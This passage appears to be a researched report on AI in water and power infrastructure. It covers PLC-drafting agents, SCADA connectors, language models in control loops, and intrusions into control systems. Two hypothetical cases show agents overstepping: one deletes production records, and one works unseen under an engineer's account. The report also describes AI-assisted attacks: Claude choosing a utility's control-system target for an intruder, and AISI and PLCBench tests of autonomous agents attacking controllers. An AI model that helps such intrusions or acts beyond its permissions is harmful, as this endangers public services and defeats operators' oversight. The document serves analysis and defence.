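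*Water utilities aren't just adopting AI. They're setting the standard* (Alexander and Edwards, 2026) reports that Edwards's research firm counted 107 AI projects led by utilities around the world in 2025. Some of the work it describes doesn't involve controlling equipment, such as a chatbot that answers questions about bills in Washington, DC. It also mentions pilots of generative AI to optimise power use and chemical dosing at Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, but not whether the AI's output reached any equipment. Alexander, who works for the water technology company Xylem, gives the rule as "AI recommends. Humans decide. Always." The systems in Hwaseong and Rennes don't appear to follow that rule for individual settings.

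The United States, where most of the survey evidence comes from, does lag. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* reports that American researchers are only now preparing to test machine-learning control of disinfection at full scale, in plants that clean wastewater for reuse. In Britain, Rockwell Automation described Severn Trent's plan for sewer pumping stations to "operate independently" on AI forecasts, but the plan is not evidence that they do so.

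Products are arriving faster than the surveys might suggest. In 2023, *GVFs in the Real World* described learning software that only made predictions at a working drinking-water plant, and named control of chemical dosing as a possible next step. By June 2026, RLCore was selling software that keeps learning while it optimises a water plant, according to Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*. The company claims savings of 15 to 25%. Because such software keeps learning, it can behave differently after installation than it did when the utility tested it.

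Counting utilities also understates how much water AI could affect. A survey that counts each utility once would give K-water, which has 43 plants in its programme, the same weight as a town with a single well.

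## Language-model agents in engineering and operator software, 2023 to 2026

Most of the AI that now adjusts infrastructure, like the software that doses water in Hwaseong, can do only one job. General-purpose language models instead entered industry through the programs that engineers use to design control systems and operators use to look things up. In October 2023, Siemens and Rockwell Automation, two large makers of PLCs, each announced that it was developing an assistant with Microsoft for control engineers. By 2026, suppliers were offering agents that draft whole control projects, and one maker of SCADA software had released a connector that lets an outside language model run scripts.

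These products may disprove the narrower claim that no language-model agent can write to physical infrastructure, depending on what stands between the model's output and the equipment. That varies a good deal between products.

### Advice in the control room

Emerson, a US automation company, makes Ovation, a control platform for power stations and water utilities. Its Ovation Virtual Advisor answers operators' questions in ordinary language, finds relevant manuals and past records, suggests why equipment is malfunctioning and recommends corrections. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* explains that the AI works in a layer beside the control system and does not control the process directly. The plant's existing control logic still issues the commands, so the assistant is at the advise level.

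Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reports that the company added a set of agents in July 2026. Each agent helps with a particular job, such as starting up or shutting down a unit, managing alarms or checking how well a control loop performs. Emerson says they guide the operator's actions under "full human oversight". Like California's outage agents, they are called agents but have no more authority over equipment than a chatbot.

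Emerson's rule is good evidence about its own products, but it is out of date as a description of AI in the power industry, because the dispatch system in Xinchang has reportedly ordered hydropower units to stop.

Human oversight also varies in quality. Emerson recommends its assistant partly as support for less experienced operators. They have the most to gain from step-by-step guidance during a difficult start-up, but they are also the least likely to notice a wrong step that an experienced operator might reject at once.

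### Agents that write control programs

In April 2026 Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which works inside TIA Portal, Siemens' software for programming its PLCs. Siemens' *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering* presents it as AI that "stops advising and starts doing". An engineer describes a machine's stations, devices and intended behaviour in ordinary language, and the agent generates a complete project in minutes. It writes PLC code and test routines, and fixes compilation errors.

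Besides changing code, the agent can edit operator screens, add hardware, set up the network that connects the devices, and configure drives, the electronics that regulate motors, according to Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent*. It can also change a property of many PLC objects at once. A person would need engineering access to do all this.

But the agent does this work in a project, a set of files describing the control system. Siemens gives the example of Prism Systems, one of the first companies to try the agent. After an initial prompt and some modifications, the agent had produced a documented function block, a reusable piece of control program, which then went into what Siemens calls "the PLC in the TIA Portal project". That PLC is an entry in the project files, and the physical controller keeps running its old program until someone loads the new one.

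On 25 November 2026, Siemens extended the agent to PCS 7, its control system for chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas plants. Engineers building such a plant start from spreadsheets that list thousands of sensors, valves and pumps and their settings. Copying this data into the control system by hand can take weeks or months. The agent picks a template for each device, creates the diagram that holds its control logic, and fills in details such as alarm limits and units. If the engineers later upload a revised list, the agent proposes changes only where the data differ. The chemical company BASF is among the first to test it.

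Siemens says that in this version the agent works in an engineering environment separate from the running plant, and that engineers review and approve all its results and decide what goes into production through their established testing procedures. The company may not aim to keep engineers in this role for every product. On the same day, Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* (2026) reported that Siemens was pushing towards autonomous production with new AI and robotics.

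Rockwell has a similar assistant in its own programming software, FactoryTalk Design Studio. In OEM Magazine's *Rockwell Automation’s FactoryTalk Design Studio Adds Generative AI Copilot*, a speaker explains that engineers can write code before choosing a controller for it. They can then type a request in the chat panel to assign the code to a particular controller, and the software adds it to that controller's default task, the list of programs it normally runs.

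At a trade fair in April 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) and Microsoft presented a more automated version. Agents generate the control logic, which then runs in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the factory. The results go back to the design software so agents and engineers can improve the program. Rockwell expected to start selling this workflow in May. In its announcement, Rockwell places all of these steps before deployment but doesn't say who has to approve the finished program.

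Siemens's agent is gaining customers quickly. At one point Siemens counted more than 100 companies in 19 countries using it. By November, the agent had customers in more than 30 countries, and Siemens reported that paid licences had more than tripled between July and October but did not give their number. Some licences may belong to firms that make packaging machines, so these figures are weak evidence of how much AI-written code runs in power stations or waterworks.

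### Why a draft is a delayed write

Drafting a control program gives a model a delayed form of write access to equipment it isn't connected to. After people approve and load the program, it opens and closes valves and may run for decades, even if the model no longer exists.

The delay gives people time to find mistakes. But drafting gives a model wider influence than operator access would, because a draft can include the rules that limit a setpoint.

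Several checks usually stand between a draft and a working plant, although engineers often use fewer of them for a small change to an existing site:

1. The programming software compiles the code, which catches malformed instructions but not wrong intentions.
2. An engineer reads the program and compares it with the specification.
3. A simulator runs it, showing how the program behaves in whatever situations someone thought to simulate.
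4. For a new system, the supplier tests the program on the actual controllers before delivery, with artificial signals in place of the plant.
5. Staff load it on site and try the devices, often one at a time, before handing the system to the operators.

These checks work best when they are independent of one another, and AI can make them less independent. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a program that starts a standby pump when the main pump fails. The agent writes the program to treat the pump as failed when its motor stops. It then writes a test that stops the simulated motor. The standby pump starts, and the test passes. But a pump can also fail with its motor still turning, if the coupling between them breaks. Water stops flowing, the program detects no failure, and the standby pump stays off. Someone who knew pumps would have asked for a flow sensor, but the test can't reveal that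 one is missing because it is based on the same misunderstanding as the code.

Siemens' agent writes both the code and the tests. In Rockwell's workflow, AI also contributes to the digital twin used to test the program. Human review still has value in both cases, but a passed test is weaker evidence than it would be if someone else had written the test.

Speed also puts pressure on reviewers. Siemens reports that projects with its agent run two to five times faster than manual work, but doesn't say whether it measured the whole job or only the drafting. If a ten-hour job that included two hours of review and testing became five times faster overall, it would take two hours, and the engineer could do the same amount of review only if drafting took no time. If only the drafting became five times faster, it would shrink from eight hours to about an hour and a half, and the review could stay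 as it was.

Some errors also stay hidden after a plant starts up. A wrong alarm limit has no effect on an ordinary day, and staff may discover it only when a tank overheats and no alarm sounds. The PCS 7 agent fills in these limits for thousands of devices. It checks its work against the engineering data, but this can't catch a limit that was already wrong in the spreadsheet.

These agents could plausibly make control programs safer. People make mistakes when they copy thousands of values by hand, and many old plants run on logic that none of their current staff fully understands. Siemens says that tracing a single interlock through a poorly documented plant can take hours. An agent that explains how a temperature signal reaches the shutdown logic could help an engineer avoid disabling that logic by accident. Siemens also reports improvements of up to 80% in "overall solution quality", but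 it doesn't define the term. Comparing the faults that staff find after start-up in AI-drafted and hand-written programs would be much more informative.

### Connectors to plant software

Until late 2024, developers usually had to write a custom connection to let a language model use another program. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. A program that supports MCP gives the model a list of tools, each with a short description. The model chooses a tool, and the program carries out the request and returns the result.

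In September 2025, the US company Inductive Automation announced an MCP connector for its SCADA platform, Ignition (Inductive Automation, 2025). The connector would give AI systems access to Ignition, including its live readings, databases, configuration and design tools. The company released an early version on 13 February 2026, which paul-griffith announced in a thread on its user forum, *Anyone testing ChatGPT ability to rewrite JSON to create content?* (2026).

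According to Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access*, the early-access version of the module had no ready-made tools. Users had to write a script for each tool, and the script runs whenever the model calls that tool. Whether the AI can only read data or also change settings, such as a pump's speed, therefore depends on those scripts. The module can restrict who uses it and which scripts it offers, but limits on the pump speed itself would have to come from the script or the underlying control system.

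A single connector installation can combine several levels of access, and someone can change them in an afternoon by adding a script. What an agent can change differs at every site and may be recorded only in the scripts. The vendor chooses the functions of BrainBox AI's assistant, so a customer can at least ask the vendor what the assistant can change.

In a survey taken at the time of download, about 75% of the connector's early users were control or automation engineers. Roughly 80% planned to have agents help develop projects, for example by writing scripts or building operator screens, and nearly as many planned to use them for data analysis and real-time troubleshooting. Inductive Automation later asked the same users whether the connector had become part of their work or had only been a "cool weekend project".

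Users described cautious examples. One wrote a set of tools and used them to build a simulator of a piece of equipment, but advised against using the tools in production without far more testing. Another made tools for browsing and reading values. A third passed on a request from a factory whose engineers couldn't find their own data and wanted a box to type questions into. The company offered no support for the early version and did not promise its usual stability.

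The connector shows that linking a language model to a SCADA system now takes little technical work. It is weaker evidence that agents are gaining write access to physical infrastructure, because a user who can write a script that operates a pump has not necessarily done so, and Ignition also runs in factories that are not infrastructure.

### Agents that inherit an engineer's permissions

AI agents can be on a plant's network even if its managers have decided against using AI. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* says that most plants have not formally deployed agents in their control systems. It argues that this protects them less than people assume, because an agent on an engineer's computer works within that person's logged-in session. If the engineer can open SCADA screens, configuration pages or a remote connection to the plant, the agent may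 be able to use them too.

The control system has no simple way to tell whether the agent or the engineer made a change. It receives a valid command from a valid account and records the engineer's name. A confirmation box would ordinarily put the change at the level of acting on approval, but it adds little if the agent can click it.

The article illustrates the risk with two invented cases. In one, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow laptop, and the agent deletes large files that turn out to be production records on a shared drive. In the other, a technician loses a remote connection after a software update. She reverses the update on an agent's advice, which restores the connection but also brings back a security flaw that the update had fixed. Both cases are plausible, but the agent doesn't send a command to physical equipment in either one, and in the second a person makes the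 change. They illustrate how unsanctioned access could arise but are not evidence of how often it does.

About three quarters of Ignition's early users connected a model to it through Claude Desktop, an application that runs on a person's own computer. Control engineers are therefore already running general-purpose agents beside control software. This is some documented evidence about the conditions for unsanctioned use, but it doesn't show such use in a working plant. The engineers' employers may well have approved, and many of the installations may have been test systems.

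Manufacturing Business Technology recommends giving each user only the permissions the job requires and dividing the network into zones, so that one account can't reach everything. This works well for an office worker or a technician with a narrow role, but less well for a control engineer, whose job requires permission to change control programs, because an agent in that engineer's session would have the same permission. A separate account for the agent, with fewer rights, would address this more directly and would also record which changes the agent made, but people can only set one up if they know about the agent.

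### Language models inside the control loop

Researchers have gone further than suppliers and studied what happens when a language model helps run a process continuously. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, note that language models are too slow for the fastest control loops, which need a response in less than a millisecond, whereas a model takes seconds or minutes. Their survey therefore concentrates on a two-layer design, in which the model acts as a slow supervisor that chooses targets and limits, and a conventional controller keeps the process steady between the model's decisions.

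In the chilled-water plant, the model might choose a new setpoint every ten minutes while the existing controller continuously adjusts the chiller to hold it. Du and Chan treat the model's faults as versions of problems that control engineers know from unreliable networks. A slow answer is a delay, so the model's choice is based on old readings. A failed request is a lost message, so the controller keeps the last setpoint it received. If the connection drops while the setpoint is 8 °C, the controller keeps the water at 8 °C even if the afternoon turns hot.

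A hallucination, in which the model produces a plausible but wrong answer, needs different treatment because the controller accepts it. The survey writes the model's choice as

θ = θ* + δ

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. If the ideal setpoint is 7.5 °C and the model chooses 8.5 °C, then δ is 1 °C. The resulting change in the controller's command is at most L × |δ|, where L measures how strongly the command depends on the setting. Suppose also that the controller and plant are input-to-state stable, which means roughly that a limited disturbance can only push them a limited distance off course. A limited error by the model then has a limited effect on the process.

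The argument depends on the error being limited. Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, which allows rare errors to be very large. Separate software that enforces a permitted range gives a firmer guarantee. If it rejects any setpoint outside 6 to 9 °C, and the ideal setpoint is also in that range, the error cannot exceed 3 °C, however badly the model hallucinates.

Even then, stability does not ensure a good result, since a controller can hold the water steady at 9 °C while the offices overheat. The guarantee also weakens if the model can change more than a target. Du and Chan's framework lets the model set controller gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation. Too high a gain can make a steady process swing back and forth, so the assumption that the underlying loop is stable may fail. This is a reason to treat operator access and engineering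 access differently.

Du and Chan call their argument a design template, not a theorem, because the researchers behind each system would have to prove that the assumptions hold. They consider the widespread lack of such proofs the field's central open problem. They also find that more capable models often come with weaker formal assurances.

A system can be stable without a proof of stability. Engineers tune many ordinary control loops by trial and error, and the agents that Joo and Kim tested usually reached their targets, though on a slow plant and behind a strict software layer. But trial and error would not be a safe way to find out whether a model and controller were stable together on a power grid, where a disturbance can spread within seconds.

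In much of the research, language models are further from the equipment. Nosrati and colleagues describe them as extending what control engineers can do, for example by drafting simulation code, checking the quality of experimental data or helping to design a controller. In their scheme for research workflows, the most autonomous level is an agent that searches the literature, filters it and drafts a report. A paper on "autonomous agents in control engineering" may therefore describe a system with no access to a plant.

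### Damage by agents acting with permission

An AI system can cause physical damage without breaking in anywhere or disobeying anyone. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which AI-assisted security research accidentally destroyed industrial hardware. The AI was doing a job that its users at Vedere Labs, the research arm of the security company Forescout, had given it.

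The case shows that a mistake in software work can have physical consequences, but it is a narrow example. No public service depended on the hardware, and the researchers had to give the AI a lot of guidance, so the mistake can't be attributed to an agent acting alone. The OECD entry is also an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so it is weak evidence of exactly what went wrong.

Other kinds of authorised software have caused milder problems in working buildings, such as the muggy rooms at the Las Vegas courthouse. That episode became public because a government agency was evaluating the product. A private plant has much less reason to publish a similar failure and may not recognise one. If an agent sends a bad setting through an engineer's account, the mistake will appear in the plant's records as the engineer's.

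## Intrusions into control systems, before and after AI assistance, 2010 to 2026

An AI system without permission to change a plant could still gain write access by breaking in, or by helping a person break in. People broke into control systems long before language models could help them, and what they achieved is a baseline for judging how much difference AI makes. The baseline is incomplete, for some of the same reasons that agents' mistakes stay hidden.

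### Who keeps count

No organisation has a complete list of control-system incidents. Government response teams count the cases that victims report. Security companies count the incidents they find while working for customers, and researchers compile lists from news stories and company statements.

Incident counts include different kinds of events. In the 2015 fiscal year, the US government's industrial response team, then called ICS-CERT, handled 295 incidents, but it found evidence of an intruder in the control system itself in only about 12% of them. The security company Waterfall counts only publicly reported attacks that had physical consequences, and found 76 in 2024. Most of those involved ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment. Production often stops because the company can't operate without its office computers or shuts the plant as a precaution.

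In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline closed a pipeline that carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. It stayed shut for five days, although investigators never reported that the criminals who broke into the company's network had reached the pipeline's controls. The case counts as an intrusion with physical consequences, but not as one in which intruders gained write access. Totals that combine the two kinds of case overstate how often intruders have gained that access.

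Other events are never listed, or are listed late. Control room staff can mistake an intrusion for a broken sensor or a colleague's error, and small utilities often lack the records or specialists to tell the difference. The heating failure in Lviv, Ukraine, in January 2024 became publicly known as a cyberattack only six months later. For a Ukrainian power cut in October 2022, the delay was 13 months. Russia was also firing missiles at the grid at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the intruders added to the disruption.

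Reported counts can also grow for weeks. After hackers disrupted water systems in Minnesota in late July 2026, the FBI had reports from at least seven states, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026), published the same day, gave a total of at least 12 states. CISA first gave a number of water systems in late August, when it said more than 100 had been targets in July.

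TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* keeps CISA's word, "targeted", but Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026) changes it to "hit" in the headline. A system in this count may have lost water pressure, or its water may not have been affected.

### Oldsmar

The water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, supplies about 15,000 people. On 8 February 2021, the county sheriff announced that an intruder had taken over an operator's screen three days earlier. The intruder had raised the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that makes water less acidic, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once. Officials said the treated water would have taken at least a day to reach homes and that other checks would have caught the problem first.

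In 2023 Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time of the incident, said that an employee had probably made the change by mistake, and called it a "non-event". The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion was the cause.

By then, officials, journalists and security companies had spent two years citing Oldsmar as proof that hackers could try to poison a town's water. Anyone who compiled a list of incidents from the news in 2021 would have included it, and they have no obligation to correct the entry. Because there are so few reports of attempts to change what is in drinking water, one doubtful case also distorts a count of them more than it would a count of ransomware attacks.

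A person caught the bad setpoint, which was 111 times the normal value, only after an intruder or an employee had entered it. An enforced range, like the one Joo and Kim put between their agents and the air-handling plant, would have blocked it in either case.

### Physical effects before AI assistance

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had been changing the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, had spent years on it and knew the plant in great detail.

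Later intruders have had much less lasting effect on equipment or services. The table lists six of the best-documented cases, and investigators did not attribute the effect on the equipment to AI in any of them.

| Date | Place | Physical effect | Duration | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | Ukraine, three regional power companies | Power cuts | 1 to 6 hours | About 225,000 customers |
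| 17 December 2016 | Kyiv, Ukraine | Power cut after one substation went dead | Just over an hour | No reliable count; the area used about a fifth of the city's electricity |
| 25 November 2023 | Aliquippa, Pennsylvania | A pumping station lost automatic control | No loss of water | None lost supply |
| January 2024 | Lviv, Ukraine | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating and hot water in freezing weather | Almost two days | About 100,000 |
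| 7 April 2025 | Bremanger, Norway | A dam valve opened fully and released about 500 extra litres a second | About four hours | None |
| 29 December 2025 | Poland | More than 30 wind and solar sites lost contact with grid operators, and some control equipment was ruined | No loss of electricity or heat | None lost supply; one target, a heat and power plant, serves almost 500,000 customers |

Most of these figures come from the victims or from official investigators. The main public account of the Lviv outage comes from Dragos, a US industrial security company. In the Polish case, the national response team, CERT Polska, suspected that a language model had helped write one of the data-destroying programs. The intruders used that program on a manufacturing company's computers, not on the energy sites.

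All of these outages lasted less than two days, often mainly because staff intervened. In 2015, Ukrainian crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. At Aliquippa, workers ran the pumps manually, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the attack caused no major disruption.

The control equipment often took longer to recover than the service. The Ukrainian companies worked without full remote control for months after power returned. The Polish wind and solar sites kept generating electricity, but their owners had to repair or replace the damaged devices.

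A small supplier may have fewer backup options than a city. CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed the attack on Aliquippa. From November 2023 it compromised at least 75 controllers of the same make, according to longform.social. In the same campaign, about 180 homes in rural western Ireland lost water for two days, about as long as Lviv went without heating.

Some processes also had plenty of physical margin. The river below the Norwegian dam could carry about 40 times the extra flow, so four hours of it did no harm. Safety systems have helped too, though intruders have reached at least one of them. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the safety instrumented system, the automatic last resort that is supposed to work even if every other layer fails. Their interference made it shut the plant down, as it should when something is wrong with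 it.

Many intruders may not have wanted lasting damage. Alex Orleans, head of threat intelligence at the email security company Sublime Security, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran generally seems to want psychological effects more than outright destruction. A slogan on an operator's screen is enough to produce such effects. The people who opened the Norwegian valve posted a video of it.

Manual control, physical margin and working interlocks would also limit an intruder who wanted lasting damage, but a preference for publicity would not. The short outages are therefore better evidence of what past intruders chose to do than of how much damage a determined one could cause.

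### American water systems in 2026

In April 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, US agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran had compromised PLCs in the United States. The advisory reported weakened controllers, false data on displays and, in some cases, "operational disruption and financial loss" (quoted in The National's *Live updates*, 2026). The agencies judged that the hackers were trying to disrupt services there, and described the group as separate from CyberAv3ngers but related to it.

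The advisory is good evidence that intruders had changed how some equipment worked. But the press accounts of it don't give the names of the sites, the length of any outage or the number of people affected, so its cases can't be compared with those in the table.

A further advisory on 22 July described more serious access. The FBI and CISA had observed Iranian hackers changing the programs in PLCs, which let systems enter "unsafe conditions without notifying operators of the anomalies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. These hackers had engineering access and could also keep people from noticing that something was wrong, the protection that had mattered in many of the earlier cases.

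The attacks in Minnesota began four days later. CPO Magazine's *Cyber Attack by Suspected Iranian Hackers Hits 36 Minnesota Water Utilities* dates them to 26 and 27 July. Some utilities' systems went offline, and the city of Braham asked residents to use as little water as possible until it had fixed the problem.

Elsewhere, some facilities flooded or lost water pressure, according to a summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. Low pressure can let dirty water into the pipes, so several utilities told customers to boil their water. Officials reported no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe.

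WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most affected utilities kept running by switching to manual control. The campaign therefore looks much like the earlier cases, but with many more targets. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems*, however, calls the margin in Minnesota narrow. The towns relied on water already in their towers, quick responses from operators, and the ability to work by hand. If pumps can't refill a tower for long enough, the pressure falls whatever the operators do. Running a plant manually for weeks is also hard on a utility with only a few employees.

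CPO Magazine says that federal authorities linked the attacks to Iranian hackers, but OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that the government had not officially named anyone as responsible by 12 August. CISA still had not named anyone when it published its count two weeks later. OPB also reports possible victims outside the water sector.

The group that hit Aliquippa provides the clearest evidence of how the intruders' abilities have changed. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research published on 30 November by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2023 the group was putting slogans on screens. After 18 months of further work, it was altering control programs and falsifying the values that operators saw. It had moved from vandalism to the kind of access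 used in Stuxnet, although Stuxnet's makers also knew exactly how to cause physical damage with that access.

None of these accounts shows that AI contributed to the July disruptions. Investigators can tell what a command did to a pump without knowing whether a person or a language model wrote it, so most incident records contain little evidence of whether AI was involved.

### A water utility in Monterrey

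The best-documented use of AI against a water utility is known only because researchers recovered the intruder's files. In February 2026, Gambit Security found a large collection of files from a campaign against Mexican government organisations. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos examined more than 350 of the files, most of them AI-written programs, and published its findings in May as *AI in the Breach*.

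The intruder, who remains unidentified, got into the utility's office network in January. After that, Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran most of the programs, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the data that came back.

The intruder asked Claude to explore the office network and gather information. Claude found a server with an interface to the utility's control systems, identified what the interface was for, and rated it an important target, although the intruder had not mentioned industrial equipment and showed no sign of knowing much about it. Claude's attempts to get in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever reached the control network.

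Claude chose the target, but it did so while carrying out the intruder's broad request, so it was not acting against the person directing it. Many criminals who break into a utility's office network would not recognise a control-system interface or know why it mattered, which until now has given utilities some protection. Claude gave the Monterrey intruder that knowledge within hours.

Dragos concluded that the models had not provided any new way of attacking industrial systems, and said it had seen no real case of AI compromising and disrupting infrastructure on its own. The company sells security for industrial networks and would profit from more alarm, which makes these findings more credible. It has a clearer interest in its other conclusion, that prevention is no longer enough and utilities also need to monitor their control networks.

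The attempt failed at an ordinary login. The Monterrey case is therefore evidence that AI can help more intruders get as far as trying to enter a control system, but not that it can help them get in.

### The August advisory

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA) published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a warning about AI-written programs aimed at Siemens controllers. The agencies described the activity against US installations as "reconnaissance and capability development" and judged that its likely purpose was to prepare to disrupt critical infrastructure later.

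The advisory mentions the actors writing data to controllers as well as reading it, possibly as a test or to prepare for a later attack. If those controllers were running real plants, the actors already had some write access. The advisory doesn't say whether the writes had any physical effect, and it describes disruption as something the actors were still preparing for. It names no group or country and doesn't specify which plants were involved or how many victims there were.

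The agencies called the use of AI an "evolution" in the actors' capabilities but made no claim about scale. Some press reports went further. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* said in its headline that the hackers were hitting US infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale". WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a notice from the organisation through which American water utilities share security warnings, kept to the agencies' wording.

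The advisory was also easy to conflate with the attacks on water systems because it came a few weeks after them. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) mentions both but reports that the agencies did not attribute the AI-assisted activity to anyone. The same people could be responsible for that activity and the water system attacks, but nothing published so far establishes this.

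The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack programs for industrial equipment. They published no measurement of this, though Dragos's account of Monterrey also suggests it. Owners may also not know they are at risk, because an outside company with remote access to their controllers may have left them exposed.

Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation", and that the second half is easy once the first is complete. Most of the earlier record suggests that the second half is hard. Intruders have reached control systems many times but have seldom caused physical damage, and the one group known to have destroyed equipment on a large scale spent years preparing. If Proctor is right, AI that helps with the first half brings intruders much closer to causing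 physical damage, but if the second half is still hard, most of the new intruders will get in without knowing how to cause any.

### Tests of AI agents on industrial systems

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated networks in which an AI agent tries to complete an attack without human help. One of them, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system, and the attack on it has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

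In May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that this was a newer version of the model than the one it had tested a few weeks earlier. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI did not conclude from its failure that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version's success may likewise be due as much to better skills with IT networks as to any knowledge of industrial equipment.

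AISI's networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. A real utility may have staff and software watching for intruders, though small utilities often don't. Ten attempts, three of them successful, are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The result does show that a model can sometimes complete every step of an attack on a simulated industrial system, which no model had done before in AISI's tests.

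Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study the second half in *PLCBench*. They connected four commercial controllers to simulated processes, such as tanks that fill and drain. An agent started with a network connection to a controller and an instruction to push the process into a harmful state and keep it there for 30 seconds. It was not told how to communicate with the controller or which values to change. The researchers scored each run from independent records of the controller and the process, and ignored the agent's own account of the result.

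Five language models made 48 attempts each, and 75 of the 240 attempts succeeded. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded 38 times, and the next best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded 15 times.

In 98 runs, the agent never read valid data from the controller. In another 62, it changed a value that the process depended on but failed to keep the process in the harmful state. The controller kept correcting the process, and some of the simulated plants had protections that counteracted the change. Writing a value does not guarantee control of the process, just as changing a setpoint to 8 °C does not guarantee that the water reaches 8 °C.

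These results give Proctor's argument more support than the historical record does, but only for the best model. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a value that mattered, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 97. For GPT 5.5 the second half was easy, at least on simple processes that nobody was monitoring. A water network or a power station has many more interacting parts, and no published test has used one.

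When the researchers gave agents a fuller view of the simulated process, the share of runs that succeeded after a relevant write rose from 44% to 64%. An intruder who can only read a plant's data can't move a valve, but the data may make a later write more effective. Read access is therefore riskier than its place at the bottom of the five levels suggests.

*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking controllers used by water utilities. Helping a hacker is easier than completing an attack alone, as agents had to do in the tests by AISI and by Zhou and colleagues, though headlines can make such tests sound alike.

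All these tests measured models that newer ones have since overtaken. AISI's wider set of cybersecurity tasks, most of them unrelated to industry, suggests how quickly such results become outdated. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI warns that the estimates for long tasks are based on very few examples.

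Abilities like these also spread to models that their developers can't supervise. The intruder in Monterrey used commercial services, whose owners can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, then by about the end of 2026 open-weight models would match the version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower. But AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

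AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks, which would make the results easier to apply to well-protected companies. Many small water utilities have no such defences. In July 2026 they relied on operators who could notice a problem and run the pumps by hand. Neither AISI's published tests nor PLCBench included such an operator.

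## Conditions that governments set on AI control, 2024 to 2026

In December 2025, nine government agencies advised infrastructure owners who install AI to make sure their staff can still operate equipment by hand. Most of the American water utilities that hackers disrupted in July 2026 kept running because their staff could still do this. The advice is voluntary, and the most demanding binding rules, in the European Union, had not taken effect by December 2026. The binding rules already in force had few provisions on what an AI may do to a pump or a valve.

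### Advice from nine agencies

On 3 December 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber security centre published guidance with seven partner bodies from six countries. They advise owners to consider, before installing AI, whether they need it or whether an established technology would do the same job.

Their main recommendation on write access is to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", because AI may respond too slowly for some control loops and because, when it influences equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

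The guidance calls for limiting such control but does not forbid it or specify how much is too much. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, used looser wording in its press release, calling for a person in "critical decisions". An owner could follow that version and still let AI change setpoints all day, as long as a person made the decisions the owner considered critical.

Swissgrid's autopilot, which orders balancing energy without anyone approving each order, is a useful test of the advice, although Switzerland was not among the countries that issued it. Whether its control counts as limited depends mostly on the maximum size of its orders, which Swissgrid has not published.

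The agencies also recommend sending data out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing access to the network. In the chilled-water plant, the control system would copy its temperature readings to a separate server every minute, and the AI would work from the copies. An intruder who took over the AI could not use it to reach the chiller.

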